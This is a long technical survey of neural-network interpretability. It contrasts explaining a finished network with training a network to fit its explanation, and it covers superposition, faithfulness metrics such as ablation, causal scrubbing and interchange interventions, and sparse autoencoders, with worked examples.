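# Fitting the explanation to a neural network, or the network to its explanation

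## The two ways to make a network and its explanation agree

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. An explanation is a simpler description of the network's computation, in readable units, that a researcher can check against the network. Because it is simpler, it rarely matches the network exactly. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by keeping the network fixed and looking for a better explanation, or by training the network so that a simple explanation fits.

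### Networks, neurons and superposition

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes as "cascading affine linear and non-linear maps applied to vectors". Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A standard choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. A neuron is a unit that computes one such sum and applies the nonlinear function to it, and its activation is the number it produces for a particular input.

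Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose.

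That loss does not reward legible intermediate steps. A large model produces thousands of unlabeled activations per layer for every token. A natural first step is to look at what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works well in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers studied closely, where some neurons detect curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

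One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form. The paper treats a feature (roughly, a property of the input that the network represents) as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a network that uses them can hold far more features. These features interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a faint signal for others. If features are sparse, so that few are active at once, the faint signals rarely add up and a nonlinearity can filter them out.

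Their smallest demonstration trains a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each neighbouring direction. A threshold above that level removes the false reading.

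If real networks work like this, neurons are the wrong vocabulary, or set of units, for explaining them. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways out: train networks without superposition, find the overlapping directions in a finished network, or alter the training enough to make the directions easier to find. They expected the first to be easy if a weaker model was acceptable but to take a lot of computation otherwise, because superposition in effect makes a network bigger. Searching a finished network doesn't affect its performance, but the analyst doesn't know how many features to look for, and training has done nothing to make them easier to find.

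Researchers now disagree about whether real networks work like this. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the toy results carry over. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the running list of numbers that a language model's layers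 read from and add to, but not in the neurons. The dispute affects the choice between strategies because retraining has less to fix if the neurons are already readable.

### The choice, stated formally

Call the network M and the explanation E, and let D(M, E) measure the mismatch between them, with zero for a perfect match. E has to come from some class of permitted explanations, such as short rule lists or sums of single-input effects; otherwise the network could serve as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is the solution of

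minimize D(M, E) over E, with M fixed.

Conformity training changes the network as well. With L(M) for the loss on the task, it solves

minimize L(M) + γ · D(M, E) over M and E together,

where γ is a number that sets how much a good fit is worth in task performance. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training. As γ grows, the network moves towards the class of functions that the permitted explanations can express exactly. Some designs skip the penalty and build the restriction into the architecture, so that D is zero from the start.

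In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) worked out the first problem for explanations of single predictions. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear function to the network in the neighbourhood of one input. The methods differ only in how they define the neighbourhood and the error. If the network belongs to the class of simple functions used for the explanation, a suitable method can recover it exactly. If it lies some distance from that class, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will have an error of at least that distance in some other neighbourhood. A better search over E cannot remove this limit, because the distance is a property of M and the class.

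The second problem appears almost word for word in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019). At each training step, the method samples points around a training example, fits a linear function to the network's predictions there, and adds the squared error of that fit to the loss. On a set of regression problems, this reduced the mismatch between the network and later LIME-style explanations by at least about a quarter, and often by more than half, with equal or slightly better accuracy. The datasets were small, with at most 102 input columns, and each model trained in minutes, so the result shows that explanations can be improved without losing accuracy, but not that this is usually possible.

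What counts as agreement depends on what D compares. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their steps also match. An explanation can have perfect behavioural faithfulness and still be wrong about the mechanism. The problem is more acute in conformity training, which reduces the D used in the loss but does not correct differences that D doesn't measure.

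### A worked example

For example, a network might take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and compute f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. The last term is an interaction, which contributes only when both inputs are 1. If the permitted explanations are additive, meaning a constant plus a separate effect for each input, the one with the smallest mean squared error is −0.5 + 2·x1 + 2·x2.

| x1 | x2 | Network f | Additive explanation | Error |
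|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The mean squared error is 0.25. The network's outputs have a variance of 2.25, so the explanation accounts for 89% of it. But the explanation predicts that switching x1 on always raises the output by 2. The true rise is 1 when x2 is off and 3 when x2 is on, so every such prediction is off by 1. The unexplained part of the output, here ±0.5, is called the residual, and no additive explanation can make it smaller unless f changes.

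The other strategy is to train the network to be additive, which removes the mismatch. The effect on task performance depends on the data. If f was the true function, the best additive network is the same −0.5 + 2·x1 + 2·x2, and the 0.25 becomes task error, a small example of the capability this strategy can lose. Intermediate settings split the residual between task error and mismatch. With γ = 1, the best network keeps half of the interaction, and both errors are 0.0625. Their sum is half of the original 0.25, because halving an error quarters its square, but both the network and its explanation are now somewhat wrong.

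Suppose instead that the training data never contained the case where both inputs are on. Then x1 + x2 and f both fit the data perfectly, so choosing the additive network does not increase the training loss. They differ only at (1, 1), where x1 + x2 gives 2 and f gives 4, and the training loss gives no evidence about which is right.

Another option is to use a richer class of explanations. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe additive models with extra terms for pairs of inputs, and one such term removes the whole mismatch here without changing the network. But twenty inputs have 190 pairs, and allowing interactions among any number of them gives about a million terms, too many for anyone to read.

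Residuals of this kind mislead people in practice. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model on the passenger records of the *Titanic* and asked why it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Their additive method credits the inputs one after another. Travelling second class lowered his predicted chance by 7 percentage points when the method considered class before age, but raised it by 48 when it considered age first. The model had learned that the effect of age depends on class, which a list of separate effects cannot show.

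### The case for building interpretable models, and the case for explaining finished ones

The best-known argument for changing the model comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equal to it and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. It can also agree for the wrong reasons. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model relied on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

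Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the model and repair the data brought larger gains. Rudin grants that such models take more expertise, and that finding the best one is often computationally hard.

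The logical half of Rudin's argument applies most strongly to explanations that stand in for an entire model. An explanation of one narrow behaviour can be accurate without making the network redundant. The empirical half rests mostly on structured data, where each column already means something. Rudin limits the claim to such data, adding only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without loss of accuracy. A language model's input has no such columns. COMPAS is also not a strong comparison, because experts designed it by hand rather than producing it with a learning algorithm. For large networks, Rudin's argument requires that the many models that fit the data include one that is readable and equally accurate, and the Florida rules can't establish that.

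The case for post-hoc methods is largely practical. They apply to any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy, and Weld and Bansal point out that one can attach them to whichever technique currently performs best. Companies mostly use general-purpose networks that somebody else trained, and few have the staff to design their own. Post-hoc methods also matter for safety, because if the network in use is the one under suspicion, an explanation of a retrained substitute would describe the wrong network.

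Some theorems count against this. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a person who knows only that a decision function belongs to some broad class, and who then sees its output at one point and an explanation of that output. They call the explanation informative if the set of functions compatible with it is less complex than before. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions, because the slope at one point barely constrains the function elsewhere. They become informative once the class has limits on slope and curvature, and SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees. So an explanation of a single prediction is informative only if the function is already simple or the explanation comes with a guarantee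 for a whole region around the point. This is close to a mathematical argument for conformity training, but it covers methods that treat the network as a black box on tabular data, not research that studies the network's parts.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs extend the complaint to that research. They argue that standard training rewards only good predictions, so readable internal units "were never created" and post-hoc methods look for something that has no reason to be there. The evidence on neurons counts against a claim that strong. InceptionV1 developed curve detectors without being trained to, and if Cammarata is right about later networks, legible units form in large numbers in the same way. The evidence is still consistent with the weaker claim that ordinary training doesn't guarantee legible units.

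*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), an earlier position paper with the same first author, criticizes both the intrinsic and post-hoc paradigms. The intrinsic paradigm holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the post-hoc paradigm holds that finished black-box models can be explained too, even if it is difficult. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies a method as intrinsic if its readable parts are part of the model's computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output.

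Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues object that intrinsic designs usually make only part of the network readable. Attention layers, for example, compute a weighted sum, and the weights look like a ranking of the input words. In older translation networks, however, an opaque network had already mixed the words together before the sum was computed, so a large weight on position five need not mean that word five mattered. They describe post-hoc research as a cycle in which one group proposes a method and another debunks it. Their clearest case is probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. Probes did about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. They conclude that both approaches have "few success stories", which is a judgement on literature they selected rather than a measurement.

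They sketch three alternatives that optimize an otherwise ordinary network to be explainable. The first trains the network until an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it, meaning that the explanations accurately describe what the network computes. The second trains it on inputs with pieces missing, so that deleting a word to test its importance produces an input similar to those it was trained on. The third has the model write its own explanations, but they see little evidence so far that these are faithful, because the people who supply the training examples don't know how the model works either.

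Some researchers have tried the first of these by training an explainer, which picks out the important parts of an input, jointly with a predictor that sees only those parts. But the explainer often learned to encode the answer in its choice of parts, and the predictor learned to decode it. The two agreed very well, but the explainer, itself a black box, was now working out the answer. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that any new method should start from a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that works for every explanation of the same kind.

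## How to measure whether an explanation fits a network

A definition of faithfulness is only useful if some experiment could show that an explanation is unfaithful. The standard experiments are interventions, in which a researcher changes a value inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The easiest interventions give a whole layer a single score. Harder ones need a precise hypothesis about what each part computes, but they can rule out explanations that pass the easy tests.

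### Loss gap and loss recovered

Many explanations are simplified copies of a layer's activations. Researchers often produce these copies with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. To test the copy, a researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the layer's real activations with the copy, and lets the later layers run as usual. The loss gap is the resulting rise in the model's loss.

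The loss is in nats because its formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose the loss is 2.50 nats normally and 2.70 with the explanation inserted. The gap of 0.20 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 18% lower than before, since e^−0.20 is about 0.82.

It is hard to tell whether 0.20 is a lot. Researchers therefore usually add a third run in which they ablate the layer, most often by setting its activations to zero, and report the fraction of the damage that the explanation avoids:

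loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with explanation) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the ablated loss is 4.50, this gives (4.50 − 2.70) / (4.50 − 2.50), or 90%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE scores 0% on this scale if it always outputs zeros and 100% if it copies its input perfectly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still computes the measure from the same three runs.

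However, the percentage depends heavily on the ablation, even though the gap stays at 0.20 nats. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 10.50, the same explanation would have recovered 97.5%. If the researcher had inserted the layer's average activation instead, and the loss had risen only to 3.00, the explanation would have recovered 60%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed that the percentage of loss recovered can overstate how well an explanation fits. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, the list of numbers that its layers share. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor explanation looks good by comparison. The SAE did much worse on a scale they consider more natural. With it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well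 as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The gaps in more recent work are not negligible either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports gaps for nine open models, from 0.08 nats for GPT-2 to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B, which means the probability of the correct token is roughly 8 to 21% lower. Letting a single direction of the activations bypass the SAE reduced the gap by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by no more than 11% in any other model. So the size of a gap alone doesn't show whether it comes largely from one badly copied direction or from many small errors.

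The average loss can also stay the same while individual predictions change, because improvements on some tokens offset damage on others. Gao and colleagues therefore also compare the full probability distributions before and after the replacement. A bigger problem is that none of these measures tests whether the features mean anything. An SAE with unlimited features could copy the layer perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with a separate feature for every possible activation and only one active at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

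Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found a milder version of this problem in practice. They scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, and one design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse than others at reconstruction but substantially better at separating concepts. They call a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient", and the same seems true of a small loss gap in general. A large gap counts against an explanation, but a small one only means the explanation has kept most of the information the later layers use.

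### Ablating the circuit and everything else

Many explanations are about one behaviour instead of a whole layer. For these, researchers identify a circuit, a small set of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour. They can test whether the circuit is sufficient by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. It may be sufficient but not necessary if the network has a backup mechanism, and a part that feeds everything later in the network may be necessary but do very little alone.

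Both checks require choosing what replaces the ablated values. For example, suppose a component always outputs either 9 or 11 on the prompts under study. Later layers use the constant part, 10, to predict that a name comes next, and the difference of ±1 to determine which of two names it is.

- Zero ablation inserts 0. The later layers lose both pieces of information, and they may receive a value that they never met in training.
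- Mean ablation inserts 10. The later layers still know that a name comes next, but not which one.
- Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another randomly chosen prompt, so 9 or 11. The later layers get a definite answer about which name it is, and half the time it's the wrong one.

These experiments can give different results because they test different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny network whose correct circuit they knew because its weights were compiled from a short program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the network, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection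 seems irrelevant. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade three search algorithms that resample, and all three seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues then looked at the most studied circuit in a language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit in 2023, measured the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one, and found that the circuit alone kept 87% of it. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure in ways that all seemed reasonable, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, resampling instead of using means, or ablating at every token position. Some versions gave scores above 100% and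 others below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, as one would expect if it inserts misleading rather than neutral information.

Even with a fixed procedure, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. They also conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that mechanism for granted. A claim like "this circuit is 87% faithful" is incomplete without the worst case and the type of ablation.

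### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters, but not what it computes. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced a way to test hypotheses about what each part computes. Its example is a network that takes three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

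If that is correct, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Choose a random reference input and start at the network's output.
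2. For each important part that feeds into the current one, choose a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value as on the reference input.
3. Treat this new input as the reference for that part, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into it, until reaching the network's inputs.
4. For parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, use activations from a random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

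If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should be about the same as the original loss. Redwood reports this loss as a percentage, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

The researchers tried this on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They made one claim about which parts of the network pass information to the output, and two about how those parts get it. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the other two, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. In a two-layer language model, that account scored only 35%. The score rose to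 86% when they expanded the account to let information flow through several more pathways.

A wrong explanation can still score highly. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a part detects. It checks only which inputs a part treats alike, so describing a part as signalling "more than 3" would pass even if it signals "3 or less". Redwood Research adds that a hypothesis can score too well by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour. The procedure can also become very slow, because the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially.

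It is also unclear how high a score an explanation needs to count as good. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote in the comments that they had been wrong to think they could interpret the numbers, and could not say whether such scores meant "basically wrong" or "mostly right". Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Another commenter replied that explanations of some very small networks had done well on the test. These remarks are informal, but the low score for induction is hard to dismiss because many researchers had thought they understood that mechanism.

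### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention makes a replacement that may change the output and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the explanation is a small program, and the researcher matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The researcher runs the program and the network on a "source" input and records the values of one variable and its matching part. The researcher then runs both on a "base" input, overwrites the variable and the part with their recorded values, and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the program agree.

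Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. It has two internal units and outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

The network gives the correct output on all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that h1 stores x1, h2 stores x2, and the output is true if both are 1. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1), the base, and replacing h1 with its value from a run on (1, 0), the source. Under this explanation, the output should be true, because x1 = 1 in the source and x2 = 1 in the base. But in the network, h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.50, and their sum of 0.95 gives false.

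There are sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 tests. Six fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. The explanation ignores the two weights of 0.05, but the network needs both to get the sum above 1. So the explanation has behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness, and it would score perfectly on any test that checks only inputs and outputs.

In a large network the researcher can only sample pairs, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with the second problem by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those, and rotating back. The researcher then has to search for a good rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the search allows arbitrarily complicated mappings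 instead of a rotation, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the algorithm explains the network.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. In support of this restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored such a variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found nonlinear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. So the restriction is sensible, but it is an assumption about how networks store information that the test doesn't check.

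### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

All of these tests check whether changing the explanation and changing the network lead to corresponding results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general theory that covers ablation, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs turned similar ideas into five conditions that a developer could train a model to meet. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that satisfy all five.

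| Condition | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explanation's units are part of the computation that produces the output | A probe finds a property in the activations that the network never uses |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, within a tolerance | A unit looks important, but removing it changes little |
| Validity | Training has prepared the network for the intervention | Zeros replace a word, and the network has never met such an input |
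| Interpretation | Each unit's description is accurate | A unit labeled "sports" also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The units account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Most of the prediction comes from the unexplained residual |

Let Δ be the observed change in the network's score for an output token after an intervention, and Δ̂ the change the explanation predicted beforehand. Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| to be at most a tolerance ξ. The additive explanation in the previous section was always off by 1 about the effect of switching on x1, so it satisfies agreement only if ξ is at least 1, which is half the predicted effect.

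Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation's numbers correctly predict the effects of interventions. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the names are right and the named part accounts for enough of the network's behavior to matter. The distinction is useful for the "sports" unit, because the explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone turns the unit down and still mislead anyone who concludes from the label that gender plays no role. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept's numerical value carries information that its name does not describe.

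The tests so far mostly concern causal faithfulness. A common way to test a feature's name is to have a language model write a description of the feature from examples that activate it, then use the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score even though it also covers many texts that don't activate the feature. The score also needs a baseline, such as shuffled names or random concepts.

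Validity is hard to combine with the stronger tests. In the two-unit network, no input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.50, so the interchange intervention that exposed the bad explanation put the network in a state it could never reach on its own. Someone could defend the explanation on those grounds. But if researchers allow only states that occur naturally, they may not be able to distinguish two mechanisms that always act together.

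Whether an explanation meets the coverage condition also depends on how one measures coverage. Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the contributions from named concepts and from "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. They then divide by the total including the residual. If named concepts contribute 2, unknown ones 7 and the residual 1, coverage is 90%, although concepts named in advance contribute only 20% of the total.

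Guide Labs built its language model Steerling-8B around these conditions, so the company has a commercial interest in them. Because the model adds up concept contributions just before its output, its design guarantees nativeness and exact agreement for changes to those contributions. Meeting these two conditions is therefore not an experimental finding, and the evidence has to come from interpretation and coverage. Madsen and colleagues also state that the definition offers a guarantee for particular questions about a model but doesn't make the whole model understandable. The layers that compute the concepts can be as opaque as those of any other network.

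### What a faithful explanation can still get wrong

An explanation can closely match a network's outputs without capturing the accuracy that justifies using the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions, which most people would call a faithful explanation. But it accounted for only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

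The network explains only 9 percentage points more variance than the ordinary linear model, and the copy leaves out 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. That 8% can easily include most of what made the network better. The copy probably did worse than the linear model because it also learned the network's errors. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 result looks similar, with 98.2% of the loss recovered but most of the benefit of the last 90% of the training compute gone.

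Eshbaugh's second experiment trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear copy accounted for roughly 65% of the variance in the network's predictions, both in that range and in the richest 10% of areas. The copy predicted actual prices much worse than the network did in the middle range, but better in the richest areas. Measuring only how well the copy matched the network would not have revealed this reversal. The experiments used small networks and two standard datasets, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Researchers can check for it with fairly little extra work by reporting the explanation's error on the task itself, next to that of a simple model trained from scratch.

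In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that scientists cannot validly infer how the world works from an explanation of a network, even if the network is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy measures how well the network's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network, but neither measures whether the network's mechanism matches the one in nature.

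In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that technicians place on an image to label left and right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers showed which source an image came from. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

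Testing at new hospitals revealed that problem, but it wouldn't reveal a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere, as the patient's position on the table might. Oh and Jin's last case is a network with no misleading features that gets every answer right through a process different from nature's. A faithful explanation of that network would be wrong about the disease.

They also answer an objection that matters for conformity training, that one could force the network to have the right structure in advance. They accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the real structure, but only because the modeler already knew it and put it there. Below the level of detail the modeler specified, the network can still work differently from nature.

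This argument seems correct, but it is weaker when people want to know about the network itself. Someone deciding whether to use the X-ray system in a hospital needs to know that it reads the markers, and a faithful explanation shows this.

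## Fitting an explanation to a finished network

Since 2023, the most popular way to explain a finished language model has been to keep its weights fixed and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. More elaborate versions are designed to copy the network's steps as well as its internal states. In all of them, the researcher makes many decisions, such as how many features to look for, and the explanation reflects these decisions as well as the network.

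### Training a sparse autoencoder

SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, a method that learns to rewrite activations as short sums may recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

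They ran the model on ordinary text and saved its activations at one layer, each of them a list x of 512 numbers. In the notation of most later work, an SAE computes

c = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·c + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns x into a longer list c, which holds the strength of each feature. The decoder, on the second line, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up to get x̂, the copy. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of constants to minimize

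‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|cᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the total strength of the active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE's features should represent.

The researcher chooses where to collect the activations, how many features the dictionary has, and how many can be active at once. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through, where they expected to find many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, with dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features and a target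 of 80 or 160 active ones. These settings are reasonable, but the researchers chose the targets of 80 and 160 rather than discovering them in the network.

The sparsity term also affects which features appear. Suppose a layer stores "French" and "legal text" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a French contract activates both at strength 1. An SAE that uses two features has a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also contains a single "French legal text" feature, pointing halfway between the two, the SAE can produce the same sum by activating that feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. So if French contracts are common enough to justify a place in the dictionary, training will tend to create the combined feature, even though the network in this example stores the two concepts separately.

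The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is (1 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's value for the feature is 0.9. Gao et al. avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values of c, with k fixed in advance. He et al. instead give each feature its own learned threshold and penalize the number of active features. Both changes fix the shrinkage, but limiting the number of active features strengthens the incentive to combine them, because the French contract then uses one feature instead of two.

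Many features in a large dictionary may also never be used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that SAEs could extract readable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in one of that paper's SAEs were alive, meaning they had activated at least once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their own largest SAE, partly by adding a loss term that uses dead features to model the error the active ones leave.

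### Naming the features and putting the copy back

Training produces a numbered list of directions, whose meanings someone must then work out. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each direction, and scored each description by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real ones.

For the first five features of one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. "Instances of the letter 'W'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Even so, SAE features in the early layers scored far better on average than random directions or the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was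 not shown. Naming a feature therefore also involves choosing whether to describe what activates it or what it does.

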